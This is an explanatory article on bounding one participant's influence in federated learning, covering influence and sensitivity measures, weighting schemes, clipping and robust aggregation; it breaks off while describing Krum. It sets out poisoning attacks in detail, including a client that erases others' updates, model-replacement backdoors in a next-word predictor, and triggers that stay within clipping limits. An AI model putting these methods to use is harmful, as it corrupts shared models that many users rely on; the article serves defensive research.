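# Limiting any single user's influence on a jointly trained model

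## What one participant's influence on a joint model means

Joint training builds one machine-learning model from the contributions of several parties. These may be millions of phones that improve a shared keyboard, a few hospitals that want a better scan reader than any of them could build alone, or chatbot users whose ratings shape later versions of the chatbot. The model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts until the model's outputs fit the examples. All contributions affect the same parameters, so any one of them can change the model that everyone else gets. The size of that change depends mostly on the rule that combines the contributions, and much research on joint training looks for rules that keep a single party's effect within a known limit.

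### How parties train one model together

The best-studied arrangement is federated learning, in which the data stay where they are and only model parameters travel. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the name along with an algorithm called federated averaging, which most later work takes as its baseline. A participant is called a client. One round of training runs roughly as Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, lay it out:

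1. The server picks the clients for the round. Phones may qualify only while they are plugged in, idle and on an unmetered wi-fi connection.
2. The chosen clients download the current model.
3. Each client trains its copy on its own data, usually by stochastic gradient descent, a procedure that nudges the parameters in whatever direction lowers the error on a small batch of examples. The difference between the model the client received and the model it ends up with is its update.
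4. The server combines the updates by a formula, the aggregation rule.
5. The server applies the combined update to the shared model, and the next round starts from there.

In federated averaging the aggregation rule is a weighted mean. If client $k$ holds $n_k$ of the $n$ examples that the round's participants have between them, and its local training ends at the parameters $w^k$, the new shared model is

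$$w_{\text{new}} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w^k .$$

McMahan and colleagues knew that some clients in a real deployment would send corrupted updates, but they left this problem outside the scope of their paper, and their algorithm has no check on what a client sends.

A client's ordinary weight in this sum varies widely between deployments. In the cross-device setting, the clients are phones or similar devices. Avent and colleagues give typical orders of magnitude of a million to ten billion devices in the population, 50 to 5,000 taking part in each round, and 500 to 10,000 rounds. A phone will probably join a training task only once, and the server keeps no identifier for it. In the cross-silo setting, the clients are institutions such as hospitals or banks, which the server can identify and which can take part in every round. There may be as few as two, though *A Field Guide to Federated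 Optimization* (2021) puts the usual number at dozens or hundreds. One of five equal hospitals carries a fifth of the weight throughout training, so it has considerable influence even when it behaves normally. A phone that behaves normally, in a round with 999 others holding as much data, carries a thousandth of the weight in one round out of thousands. The concern with phones is therefore that a client will send something abnormal, or that one person will control a great many clients.

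Two other arrangements raise the same question. Parties can pool their records by giving them to one body, known in privacy research as a trusted curator, which trains the model in the ordinary way. Each party chooses its records but takes no part in the computation, so it cannot submit an arbitrary list of parameters as a federated client can. People can also pool ratings. They rate the outputs of a shared system, for instance by marking the better of two answers, and the operator fits a model to the ratings. A rating often has no correct value to check it against, so it is hard to tell an unusual rater from a dishonest one.

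### Two measures of effect

Write $D$ for everything that all the parties contributed, $D_c$ for the part that came from client $c$, and $A$ for the whole training procedure, so that $A(D)$ is the finished model. The influence of client $c$ is the difference that its absence would have made:

$$\text{influence of } c = A(D \setminus D_c) - A(D).$$

Xue, Niu and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Individual Clients in Federated Learning*, define a client's influence under federated averaging as the parameters of a model retrained without that client in any round, minus the parameters of the original model. This difference can be converted into a change in accuracy or any other test-set score. Subtracting the client's own updates from the finished model would give a different result, because after the client's first round, the other clients trained from a starting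 point it had helped to set. Calculating the exact influence therefore requires one complete retraining per client, which is rarely practical, so researchers have built methods to approximate it.

Sensitivity asks what the largest possible change would be. It takes the maximum over every pair of inputs $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one client's contribution:

$$\Delta = \max_{D,\,D'} \lVert A(D) - A(D') \rVert .$$

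The double bars stand for the length of the difference. "Differ in one contribution" can mean either that a client joined or left, or that a client swapped its data for other data. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a practical guide to privacy-preserving synthetic data, treats the second definition as about twice as strong a requirement, since a swap amounts to one removal plus one addition.

The two measures can differ widely. Suppose the model is a single number, which the server computes as the mean of the numbers clients send. Four honest clients send 1.0, 1.2, 0.8 and 1.1, so the mean is 1.025. If a fifth client sends 100, the mean rises to 20.82, and the size of that client's influence is 19.795. If the same client had sent 1.05 under the same rule, the mean would have been 1.03 and the size of its influence 0.005.

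The sensitivity of this mean has no finite value. With a fifth number $x$, the mean is $(4.1 + x)/5$, and $x$ can be any number. A client that wants the result to be $u$ can send $5u - 4.1$. To produce a mean of $-3$, for example, it sends $-19.1$. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that if the server adds up the updates with any fixed non-zero weights, a single client can make the sum equal any vector, however many parameters the model has. A small weight doesn't prevent this, because a client with a weight of one thousandth can scale its update up a thousandfold. The proof assumes that the attacker knows what the others have sent. An attacker without that knowledge can still push the result as far as it wants, but can't choose exactly where it lands.

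The example also shows that a client's influence score depends on which other clients take part. Removing the client that sent 1.2 from the honest four moves the mean by 0.058. Removing the same client when the outlier of 100 is present moves the mean from 20.82 to 25.725, a change of 4.905. The client's influence is more than eighty times larger, although it still sent 1.2, because it now helps to dilute the outlier.

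This is also why the influence measured in a finished run cannot support a promise about the next one. The client that sent 1.05 today, with an influence of 0.005, may send 100 tomorrow. Sensitivity covers everything a client might send, so a finite value holds before training starts, whoever takes part. For example, if the server accepts only numbers between 0 and 2, replacing one of five numbers can move the mean by at most 2/5, or 0.4. Norm clipping does the equivalent for long lists of parameters by shrinking any update whose norm exceeds a fixed limit. The drawback is that a worst-case figure can be far larger than anything an honest client would cause, and a rule strict enough to make it small will restrict honest clients too. For a neural network that trains over thousands of rounds, nobody can search all possible inputs for the maximum, so designers tend to bound each client's effect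 on a single round's sum and use that bound to reason about the rest of training.

### Where the measures come from

Influence comes from statistics. Xue and colleagues trace the leave-one-out test to R. Dennis Cook, who in 1977 measured how far a regression moves when the analyst deletes one observation. Frank Hampel's influence function, which they date to 1974, avoids the deletion. It mixes a tiny share $\eta$ of data at a point $x$ into a distribution $F$ and looks at how fast the estimate $T$ responds. In the notation of *On the adversarial robustness of robust estimators* (2018):

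$$\text{IF}(x, T, F) = \lim_{\eta \downarrow 0} \frac{T((1-\eta)F + \eta\,\delta_x) - T(F)}{\eta},$$

where $\delta_x$ puts all its weight on $x$. For the mean this works out to $x$ minus the mean of $F$, which grows without limit as $x$ moves away. Hampel also considered the largest value over all $x$, the gross-error sensitivity, so the worst case was part of the subject early on, though only for a vanishingly small amount of bad data. A cruder measure, the breakdown point, handles larger amounts: it is the smallest fraction of bad observations that can make an estimate arbitrarily wrong. For the mean of $n$ numbers it is $1/n$, as *On a Fast, Robust Estimator of the Mode* notes, since one outlier of sufficient size can carry the mean past any value.

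Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought Hampel's influence function into modern machine learning. To find which training examples were responsible for a given prediction, they used the function to estimate, without retraining the model, the effect of removing an example.

This sense of sensitivity comes from work on differential privacy, a guarantee that one person's data barely changes the probability of any published result. In 2006 Cynthia Dwork and colleagues showed how to provide this guarantee by adding random noise in proportion to the sensitivity. The more one person can change the answer, the more noise it takes to hide whether they did, and a plain mean of unrestricted numbers would need infinite noise because one person could change it by any amount.

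*Privacy-preserving parametric inference* (Avella-Medina, 2019) shows that a bound on an estimator's influence function can be used to set the amount of noise added for privacy, so robust estimators are easy to make private. Private estimators, however, are not always robust. Avella-Medina constructed some whose influence function is unbounded as the dataset grows, so a privacy guarantee is weaker evidence of robustness than it may seem.

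### Why a client's influence may be large

If five clients send a server 1.0, 1.2, 0.8, 1.1 and 100, the values show that the fifth client is unusual but not why. At least four explanations are possible, and they require different responses.

A client may have high influence because it has more data than the others, if the rule for combining updates gives larger datasets more weight, or because its data is honest but different. A practitioner interviewed for *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* (Kuo, Yadav and Smith, 2025) pointed out that CT scans differ between hospitals in obvious ways, such as the number of scans, and in subtle ones, such as how long technicians wait between injections of contrast dye. Influence tends to be high for data that differs in this way. Koh and Liang show that in logistic regression, a simple classification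 model, the examples that the model fits badly have more influence. A hospital that treats patients none of its partners see will therefore stand out, but its data on those patients is also why the partners should want it in the project.

A third explanation is error. The institutions in the interviews had to agree on file formats and data field names before they could train anything, and one of them could plausibly get a unit wrong. The last explanation is malice, where a client sends 100 to make the mean 20.

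Blanchard and colleagues call a client "Byzantine" if it may send anything at all, whether through error or malice, and they name stalled processes and biased samples among the ordinary causes. This makes sense for a worst-case defence, since a rule that survives a deliberate attack also survives a broken machine. It is less helpful afterwards, when somebody has to decide whether to exclude the client, ask it to fix its data, or leave it alone because it was right. Institutions can at least ask each other what happened. All 21 people whom Kuo and colleagues interviewed described projects that ran within established relationships under legal contracts. The contracts do not prevent attacks, but they give the other parties a means of retaliation that an operator with a million anonymous phones lacks.

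### Weight by data size, or equal weight

Federated averaging gives a hospital with 90% of the records 90% of the weight. Suppose this hospital is the honest client that sent 1.2, and the other three honest clients share the remaining 10% equally. The weighted mean is then 1.177. Leaving the hospital out would move the mean to 0.967, a change of 0.21. Under equal weights the change would be 0.058, so the hospital has more than three and a half times the influence when weighted by records, even though it sends the same number.

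If the aim of training is the lowest average error over all records, each client should be weighted by its share of them, $n_k/n$, so that every record counts equally. Equal client weights would give a record from a hospital with 250 records 36 times the weight of one from a hospital with 9,000. *FedVG* (2026), which proposes a different weighting, acknowledges another reason to weight by size: larger datasets usually yield more reliable local models when clients' data are alike. But it argues that when clients' data differ, the quality of a local model may have little to do with how much data it was trained on.

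Most objections to weighting clients by dataset size concern the small clients. *Federated Learning for Epileptic Seizure Prediction Across Heterogeneous EEG Datasets* (2025), a study using hospital brain recordings, warns that size weighting may bias the shared model toward the dominant hospitals. In the simulations of *When More Parameters Hurt* (2026), one client held 34,742 examples and another held 118. The large client therefore had more than 290 times the weight, and its updates systematically overwrote the small one's. The same paper cautions that strongly favoring tiny clients instead risks overfitting the model to their data.

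Papers argue about equal and size-based weights more often than they compare them directly. *Conflict, Feasibility, Faithfulness, Displacement* (2026) reports one comparison, on a dataset of pet photographs. Equal weights raised accuracy by 1.37 percentage points over size weights, with a gain in all ten repetitions, while UPGrad, a much more elaborate aggregation rule, gained 0.52 points. But the clients differed only mildly in size. The smaller half already held 43.4% of the weight under size weighting, so the result is little evidence about a federation where one member has nine tenths of the data. *Fairis* (2026) proposes weights based on how fairly each client's model treats different groups. Its basic rule gives a small and a large client with the same score equal influence, which the paper treats as a drawback, and it offers a variant that also multiplies by size.

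Institutions seem mostly to avoid choosing between the two weightings. When Kuo and colleagues asked about differences between clients' data, about as many conversations turned to the amount of data as to subtler differences. The complaint was about incentives, because the partner with the least data gains the most from the shared model. Federations therefore tend to form among organisations of similar size, which agree to contribute roughly equal amounts of data, and when the amounts are equal the two weightings are the same.

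The two schemes are also vulnerable to different kinds of manipulation. Size weighting relies on the number of examples each client reports, which a server that never sees the data cannot directly check, so a client can gain weight by overstating its count. Under equal weights, a false count has no effect, but a party that registers as ten clients gets the weight of ten. This is a Sybil attack, in which one actor uses many identities. It doesn't work against size weighting as long as the reported counts are true, because splitting a dataset among ten clients leaves its total weight unchanged. Neither scheme limits what a client can do with its weight, and the result of Blanchard and colleagues applies to both.

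### Record, user or group

A limit on influence has to specify whose contribution it limits. A cap on each record's influence offers little protection against a user with many records. Suppose changing one record can move the model by at most 0.001. A person with 500 records can then move it by up to 0.5 by changing them all, and twenty such people acting together can move it by up to 10, without any single change exceeding the cap.

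Privacy research has long called this the choice of privacy unit. *Tight and Robust Private Mean Estimation with Few Users* (2021) uses the example of patients who each have many blood-pressure readings. Protecting each reading hides any single measurement but may still reveal a patient's average, which is the medically interesting number. Protecting each patient hides the average too. Facebook used the weaker unit when it released a dataset on shared web addresses, protecting single actions but not a user's whole history (*Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems*, 2020). As *Experiments & Analysis of Privacy-Preserving SQL Query Sanitization Systems* (2025) explains, protecting whole users makes the published result less useful, because a whole user can usually change a result more than one record can, which raises the sensitivity and therefore the noise.

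On a phone keyboard, the client and the user are normally the same person. Among hospitals, "user" might mean the patient or the institution. With a cap per patient, a hospital with 10,000 patients can still move the model up to 10,000 times as far as one patient could. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the cap is for. Patients who fear exposure need a limit per patient, while partner hospitals that fear a careless or hostile member need one per hospital. Kuo and colleagues mention the choice of unit as one point where research on phones does not carry over to institutions.

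A guarantee for one user weakens quickly when users combine. Under differential privacy, one unit's data (here, one user's) can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, leaving aside a small allowance for failure. *Learning across Data Owners with Joint Differential Privacy* (2023) restates a standard lemma that changing $k$ units at once turns $\varepsilon$ into $k\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, a single user can change a probability by a factor of about 1.65. For ten users together the factor is about 148, which is too large to guarantee much. One person with ten accounts counts as ten users, so a per-user cap depends on the operator's ability to detect that the accounts belong together.

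## Plain averaging and the clipping of updates

A client can steer a plain average exactly only if it knows what the other clients have sent, and in practice it never sees their updates. Alipour and Amiri (2025), in *Power to the Clients*, show that this protects the others very little when training runs over many rounds. The server sends out a new model each round, and the change from the previous model equals the total of all the clients' updates. A client that keeps the old models can work out what the others contributed and subtract it in the next round.

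### How one client erases the others

In their analysis the server adds up gradients. A gradient is the direction in which the error rises fastest, so the server subtracts it. If $w_t$ is the shared model in round $t$, $g_k(w_t)$ the gradient that client $k$ computes on its own data, and $\alpha$ the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, then

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \alpha \sum_k g_k(w_t).$$

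Averaging instead of adding would only change $\alpha$.

The attacker, client $m$, keeps a private model $v_t$. This model starts from the same parameters as the shared one, but the client trains it on its own data alone. In the first round the client behaves normally. From then on it sends the following, which is a simplified form of Alipour and Amiri's expression:

$$u_t = g_m(v_t) + \frac{w_t - v_t}{\alpha}.$$

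The first term is the next step of the private model. The second cancels the whole gap between the shared model and the private one. Once the server has added everything up, the result is

$$w_{t+1} = v_{t+1} - \alpha \sum_{k \neq m} g_k(w_t).$$

The model retains only the other clients' gradients from the latest round, and the attacker will cancel those one round later. Alipour and Amiri call such a client a dictator. The attack works because the rule is linear. Whatever the client adds to the sum reaches the model multiplied by a fixed constant, so a single correction can undo a change of any size. The client must know $\alpha$, but it can find it by sending one very large number and seeing how far the model moves. It needs no access to the server and no information about the other clients' data.

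Suppose the model has a single parameter and each client pulls it toward its own number, with a gradient equal to the model's value minus that number. The four honest clients of the earlier example pull toward 1.0, 1.2, 0.8 and 1.1, a fifth pulls toward 3, and $\alpha$ is 0.1. If all five behave honestly, the model settles at the mean of their numbers, 1.42. Now suppose the fifth client attacks. Both the shared model and the attacker's private model start at 0, and the first round takes them to 0.71 and 0.3. In the second round the attacker sends 1.4, which is its private gradient of $-2.7$ plus 4.1 to cancel the gap between the two models. The shared model ends the round at 0.696 and the private model at 0.57. The honest clients added the difference of 0.126 in that round.

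In the long run this model settles at about 2.44. It doesn't reach 3 because the honest clients' updates pull it back more strongly the further it moves from their numbers, and one round of that pull always remains. With $\alpha$ at 0.01, it would settle at 2.92. Alipour and Amiri call the remaining pull negligible, and their experiments support this, but it is small only when a single round changes the model little.

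In those experiments, five clients trained a small neural network to recognise images, either handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset or small photographs from CIFAR-10. Each client had examples of only two of the dataset's ten classes, and every client took part in every round. The table gives the model's percentage accuracy on each client's classes, first after ordinary training and then after training in which that client was the attacker.

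| Client's classes | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, client attacks | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, client attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 96.18 | 99.63 | 39.04 | 73.65 |
| 2 and 3 | 79.25 | 93.92 | 12.51 | 65.19 |
| 4 and 5 | 66.84 | 97.43 | 31.07 | 66.51 |
| 6 and 7 | 88.12 | 98.91 | 23.74 | 73.98 |
| 8 and 9 | 66.38 | 94.42 | 52.59 | 77.06 |

In all ten attacks, accuracy on the other four clients' classes was 0.00%. For example, when the first client attacked on MNIST, the model recognised 99.63% of the zeros and ones and none of the digits from 2 to 9.

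The 0.00% scores are due in large part to how the data were split. A network trained only on zeros and ones will never predict "7", so training on one client's data alone would also produce 0.00%. The scores confirm that the other clients' influence has gone. If the clients' data had overlapped, as the data of real hospitals do, the same complete erasure would have left the others with a model that still worked on many of their cases. The attackers' gains on CIFAR-10 also look better than they are. A model choosing between two classes gets about half the answers right by guessing, so 65.19% is modest. A test on news articles split the data even more extremely, giving each of four clients a single topic. Three of the clients pushed accuracy on their own topic to 100%, which a model can achieve by predicting that topic every time.

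The result also depends on the number of clients and their constant attendance. Alipour and Amiri relaxed the attendance assumption slightly by dropping one random client from each MNIST round. The first client still reached 99.62% on its own classes and 0.00% on the rest, and dropping two clients mostly made the training curves noisier. However, an attacker that attends most rounds is typical of a small group of institutions. A phone that joins once cannot keep cancelling the other clients' updates, and those clients would continue training after it left.

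Two or three attackers can also work together by exchanging gradients, sharing one private model, and each cancelling an equal part of the gap. When the second and third clients did this on MNIST, the joint model reached 88.19% and 87.80% accuracy on their classes and 0.00% on everyone else's. Either partner can cheat, however, by secretly training a model on its own data alone and switching to it later. When one client switched in round 10, the joint model abruptly lost its accuracy on the former partner's classes. If all the clients attack independently, they cancel every honest contribution several times over, and the joint model moves toward higher error. When this was tested, the loss rose on every client's data.

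A hospital or a bank might do this to earn a larger reward. Alipour and Amiri suggest that a federation might reward its members according to how much each one's data improves the model. A member that erased the others' contributions would then appear to be responsible for all of the improvement.

### Model replacement

An attacker that expects to take part only once needs a method that works in a single round. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, had already described one, which they called model replacement. The attacker takes the current shared model $G$ and trains it into a model $X$ that performs the joint task just as well but contains a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs of the attacker's choosing. If the server takes a plain average over $n$ clients, the attacker multiplies its update by $n$ before sending it.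 With $\Delta_k$ for the update of client $k$, the new shared model is

$$G + \frac{1}{n}\Big( n\,(X - G) + \sum_{\text{others}} \Delta_k \Big) = X + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{others}} \Delta_k .$$

Late in training, the honest updates point in many directions and largely cancel, so the result is close to $X$. The attacker doesn't need to know what the others sent, because it can assume their sum is near zero.

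Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested this on a photo classifier with 100 participants, ten per round, and on a next-word predictor trained on the posts of 83,293 Reddit users, 100 per round. One backdoor made the classifier label cars with racing stripes as birds. Another made the predictor complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". After a single malicious update, the backdoor worked almost 100% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary inputs did not suffer. An attacker that controlled 8 of about 80,000 word-prediction participants could keep the backdoor working half the time on average.

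The effect of a single update faded as honest clients continued training, but even a fairly weak word backdoor stayed effective for more than 20 rounds. Backdoors inserted late, when the model was close to its final state, lasted much longer than early ones. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) describes model replacement as highly effective but less realistic in deployed systems, because it assumes a more powerful attacker. It also warns that the model may forget a lone attacker's backdoor.

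Model replacement preserves most of what the other users contributed, since $X$ starts from the shared model and the attacker wants it to remain useful. Alipour and Amiri's attacker discards those contributions. But both attacks depend on sending an update much longer than an honest one, and a server can check an update's length.

### The clipping rule

If $M$ is the maximum length, norm clipping replaces an update $u$ with

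$$\text{clip}_M(u) = \min\!\left(1, \frac{M}{\lVert u \rVert}\right) u .$$

An update of length $M$ or less passes unchanged. A longer one keeps its direction and comes out with length exactly $M$. The server then averages the clipped updates. If one of $n$ clients replaces its update $u$ with some other update $u'$, the average moves by

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\big\lVert \text{clip}_M(u) - \text{clip}_M(u') \big\rVert \;\le\; \frac{2M}{n},$$

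because two vectors of length at most $M$ lie at most $2M$ apart. Leaving a client out altogether moves the average by no more than $2M/n$ either.

In the running example, a limit of 2 reduces the fifth client's 100 to 2, and the mean becomes $6.1/5 = 1.22$. The mean was 20.82 without clipping and 1.025 without the fifth client. That client's clipped value must now lie between $-2$ and 2, so it can only move the mean between 0.42 and 1.22, a range of $2M/n = 0.8$.

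The bound assumes that the server weights all clients equally. If it weights them by the amount of data they hold, each client's share of the examples replaces $1/n$, and a hospital with 90% of the records can still move the result by $1.8M$. Clipping limits the length of an update but not its weight, so a system that relies on reported dataset sizes needs to limit those too.

A low limit also shortens honest clients' updates. With $M = 1$, clipping reduces the honest updates of 1.2 and 1.1 to 1.0. The five values become 1.0, 1.0, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.0, and their mean is 0.96, lower than the 1.025 that the honest clients would have produced by themselves. Clients with unusual data lose the most, since their updates tend to be long. With $M = 2$, an honest hospital's update of 5 would be clipped to 2, just like the attacker's update of 100, because clipping depends only on length.

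Mai, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning*, point out the same trade-off for a rule that clips after aggregation instead of before. If the server averaged first, the outlier of 100 would produce a mean of 20.82, which the server would then clip to 2.0. The model's step would be limited in size, but one client would have determined it. Mai and colleagues therefore combine the updates with a geometric median, which resists outliers better than an average. They add clipping for rounds in which most of the sampled clients are malicious, and they train on the server's own small dataset to make up for what honest clients lose.

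Peer-to-peer training has no server. Each participant averages its own model with what its neighbours send, so influence also depends on who is connected to whom. *Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning* (Syros, Yar and colleagues, 2023) reports that an attacker could plant a backdoor by controlling 5% of the participants, provided they were well connected. The paper's defence uses one clipping limit for neighbours' updates and another for the participant's own model, so that the neighbours cannot easily outweigh local training.

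### From one round to the finished model

The bound of $2M/n$ applies to one round, but people use the model after thousands of rounds. Over $T$ rounds, one client may be able to shift the final model by more than $2MT/n$, because an attacker also changes the model that the honest clients train from, which may change all their later updates. The shift would be at most $2MT/n$ if the honest clients sent the same updates regardless of what the attacker did.

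Each of those updates still has length at most $M$, so in the worst case the attacked and unattacked training runs drift apart by a further $2M$ in every round after the first. This only limits the difference between the final models to $2M/n + 2M(T-1)$. With 1,000 clients and many rounds, this bound is about a thousand times larger than $2MT/n$ and too large to be useful.

How close training comes to the worst case depends on the problem. Suppose there are 1,000 clients and a limit of 1, so that one client can move the model by 0.002 per round. If there is a single best model and honest updates close a tenth of any gap in each round, an attacker that pushes the same way every time will hold the model 0.02 away from where it would have been, whether training lasts a hundred rounds or ten thousand. Now suppose there are two good models, at $-1$ and $+1$, and honest updates always lead to the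 nearer one. If the first round would have left the model at $+0.0005$, the attacker can shift it to $-0.0015$. Even if the attacker never takes part again, the honest clients will then carry the model to $-1$, a distance of 2 from where it would have ended.

Neural networks have many such end points. Bagdasaryan and colleagues saw a similar effect in their photo classifier, though without clipping. After the single malicious update, the backdoor's success rate fell and then rose again while only honest clients were training. They think the attack had moved the model toward a region where solutions contain the backdoor, and honest training then settled on one of them. Later updates can therefore strengthen an attacker's change as well as weaken it. Clipping alone gives no guarantee about the finished model, but it can support a statistical guarantee when random noise is added in each round,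 as in Google's keyboard models.

### What clipping stopped in tests

Alipour and Amiri repeated their attack against a server that clips updates. They report that clipping stops a single attacker, though they give no accuracy figures for that run. This makes sense because the attacker has to cancel the sum of four other clients' contributions with one update, which is subject to the same length limit as each of theirs. Colluding clients did better, as the next table shows for the second and third clients working together. The figures are again accuracy in percent on each client's classes.

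| | 0 and 1 (honest) | 2 and 3 (colluding) | 4 and 5 (colluding) | 6 and 7 (honest) | 8 and 9 (honest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, no clipping | 0.00 | 88.19 | 87.80 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| MNIST, clipping | 0.43 | 65.40 | 51.28 | 10.62 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10, no clipping | 0.00 | 35.08 | 43.17 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10, clipping | 13.00 | 17.25 | 23.50 | 0.85 | 24.65 |

On MNIST, clipping lowered the colluding pair's accuracy on their own classes by about 23 and 37 points but did little for the honest clients, and two of the three stayed at or near zero. On CIFAR-10, two honest clients recovered part of their accuracy. Clipping was even less effective with three colluding clients. On MNIST, the colluding clients kept 69.78%, 52.35% and 87.01% accuracy on their own classes, while the honest client with the digits 8 and 9 remained at 0.00%. On CIFAR-10, the colluding clients had 27.90%, 22.25%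 and 37.85%, while the two honest clients had 0.00% and 1.55%.

Alipour and Amiri attribute this to the colluders forming a majority, as three out of five do, but two out of five also dominated on MNIST. This is probably because the colluders push in the same direction, so their two updates of length $M$ add up to $2M$. The three honest clients hold different digits and pull in different directions. If their updates also had length $M$ and were at right angles to one another, they would add up to only about $1.73M$. It therefore takes fewer colluders to outweigh the honest clients when the honest clients' data have less in common.

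The best-known earlier test of clipping gave more favourable results. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) used digits handwritten by 3,383 people, with 30 people in each round. The attacker tried to make the model read certain writers' sevens as ones, while honest clients also held some of those sevens with the correct label. When 3.3% of clients were malicious, about one attacker took part in every round, and when 0.33% were, one took part about every ten rounds. Even with no defence, the backdoor worked much less well once the malicious share fell below 1%.

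They then fixed the share at 3.3%, with an attacker in every round, and tried clipping limits of 3, 5 and 10. The attacker knew the limit and always stayed within it. A limit of 3 defeated the backdoor with almost no loss of accuracy on the main task. A limit of 5 was too loose, but adding a little noise made up for that. In most rounds 90% of the honest updates were shorter than 2, so a limit of 3 barely affected them.

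The study shows that clipping can do almost no harm to honest clients, but the useful range may be narrow. A limit of 3 worked and a limit of 5 did not, and Sun and colleagues give no method for finding the right value on another task. Bagdasaryan and colleagues, who combined clipping with noise on their word predictor, had had less success. With 1,000 participants per round, the attack still worked if at least 50 of them were malicious, and settings strict enough to stop it also made the model much worse at predicting ordinary words. Some backdoors also need shorter updates than others. Before clipping, the update that taught the model to end a sentence with "is delicious" had a length of 53.3, while the one for "tastes delicious" had a length of only 26.7, because "tastes" is a rarer word and the model had less to unlearn. A limit between those two values would shrink the first update but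 not the second.

### Attacks that stay within the limit

Sun and colleagues left open whether an attacker who expects to take part in several rounds could find a better strategy under a clipping limit. Later attacks suggest that one could. *DOPA* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that needs only one client. The attacker searches for a trigger, the visual pattern that activates the backdoor, that works across many slightly different versions of the model. A well-chosen trigger reduces how much the update has to change the model, so the attack doesn't rely on a large update.

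The test federation had 100 clients, with ten chosen at random per round, so the attacker could expect to take part about five times in 50 rounds. On CIFAR-10, the trigger produced the attacker's chosen label 100% of the time with a clipping limit of 1.0 and 90.64% of the time with a limit of 0.1. Accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed. A3FL, an earlier attack that also adapts its trigger, succeeded 99.24% of the time at the 1.0 limit and 23.69% at the 0.1 limit with one client. Neurotoxin, which hides its changes in parameters that honest training rarely alters, stayed below 1% at both limits.

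These numbers show how little an attacker may need to change the model. With equal weights and a limit of 0.1, a client in a round of ten can contribute a change of length at most 0.01, or 0.05 over five rounds. But part of the attack's success may not come from the update. The attacker designs its pattern to fool copies of the current model, and a strong enough pattern could fool that model without any tampering in training. Bagdasaryan and colleagues made this point about pixel patterns in general, noting that someone who can alter the input when the model is in use can cause a mistake without a backdoor. Limiting updates would not prevent that. Qin and colleagues concede that such a trigger is unlikely to appear in practice unless the attacker controls the model's input.

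The main objection to research of this sort is that it assumes too many attackers. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, note that leading attacks assumed control of up to 25% of clients, which for a keyboard with a billion installations would mean 250 million phones. They put the realistic share at no more than 0.01% for attackers who rewrite updates and 0.1% for those who can only tamper with a phone's data. Even 0.01% of a billion is 100,000 phones, which would cost $2.5 million at their price of about $25 each. The attacker would also have to break into the phones, avoid detection and keep up with changes to the app. Shejwalkar and colleagues think that anyone with those means would sooner steal passwords or commit advertising fraud. They assume that the operator has already dealt with fake clients, which the Tournesol scoring platform has to deal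 with itself.

At these shares, clipping did well in their tests against attacks meant to lower overall accuracy. The tests used three datasets, with 1,000 to 34,000 clients and 25 to 50 per round. In most settings, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point even when 1% of the clients were malicious. To check for slow damage, they also ran 5,000 rounds with 0.1% malicious clients, and accuracy fell by less than five points. Without an attack, the model reached 86.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with or without clipping. Clipping also takes little computation, which matters when a round may include thousands of phones.

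They also claim that plain averaging is highly robust in practice, which is harder to accept. Their figures conflict. With 0.01% malicious clients on a handwriting dataset, accuracy falls from 83.4% to 73.4% in the introduction but by only about two points in the discussion of results. They also score each run by the highest accuracy the model reaches in any round, which can include rounds before the first attacker appears. Most of the protection comes from sampling. With 50 clients per round and 0.01% of them malicious, an attacker appears in about one round in 200. With 5,000 per round, which they consider possible in production, at least one appears in about 39% of rounds. They acknowledge that a single attacker is enough to stop the model from learning anything further under plain averaging. A large deployment therefore needs a limit on updates even if attackers are rare.

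Their argument is stronger for clipping, but it doesn't settle the question of backdoors, which they did not test. DOPA's one malicious client in 100 is 1% of the federation, a hundred times the share they consider realistic. If a phone network samples 1,000 clients per round and 0.01% of its clients are malicious, an attacker still appears about once in ten rounds, as often as in the DOPA experiments. But a client in a round of 1,000 has a hundredth of the weight it would have in a round of ten, so under the same clipping limit it can move the model only a hundredth as far. Neither study establishes whether a well-chosen trigger could succeed with so little influence, since the main DOPA experiments use 100 clients.

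A federation of 100 clients is closer in size to a group of institutions, as is Alipour and Amiri's federation of five. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider attacks on updates implausible among institutions for a different reason. They cite the contracts between members and the professional upkeep of software at banks and hospitals, which an attacker would have to break into and remain inside for a long time. These reasons concern the likelihood of an attack rather than the damage it would do. Two colluding members out of five can be enough to take over the model even after clipping.

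## Medians, trimmed means and Krum

Clipping limits the size of each update separately, so two clients that push the same way can still outweigh three honest ones whose updates point in different directions from one another. Robust aggregation rules compare the updates with one another and give little or no weight to those far from most of the others. Most of these rules require the operator to choose $f$, the largest number of Byzantine clients that the rule should withstand among the $n$ in a round.

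### Three rules on the same five numbers

To compute the coordinate-wise median, the server sorts the clients' values for each parameter separately and keeps the middle one. In the running example, the sorted values are 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 100, so the median is 1.1.

The trimmed mean also works parameter by parameter. It drops the $f$ largest and the $f$ smallest values and averages the rest. With $f = 1$ it drops 0.8 and 100, and the mean of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 is again 1.1.

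Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed in 2017, compares whole updates:

1. For each update, the server computes the squared distance to every other update.
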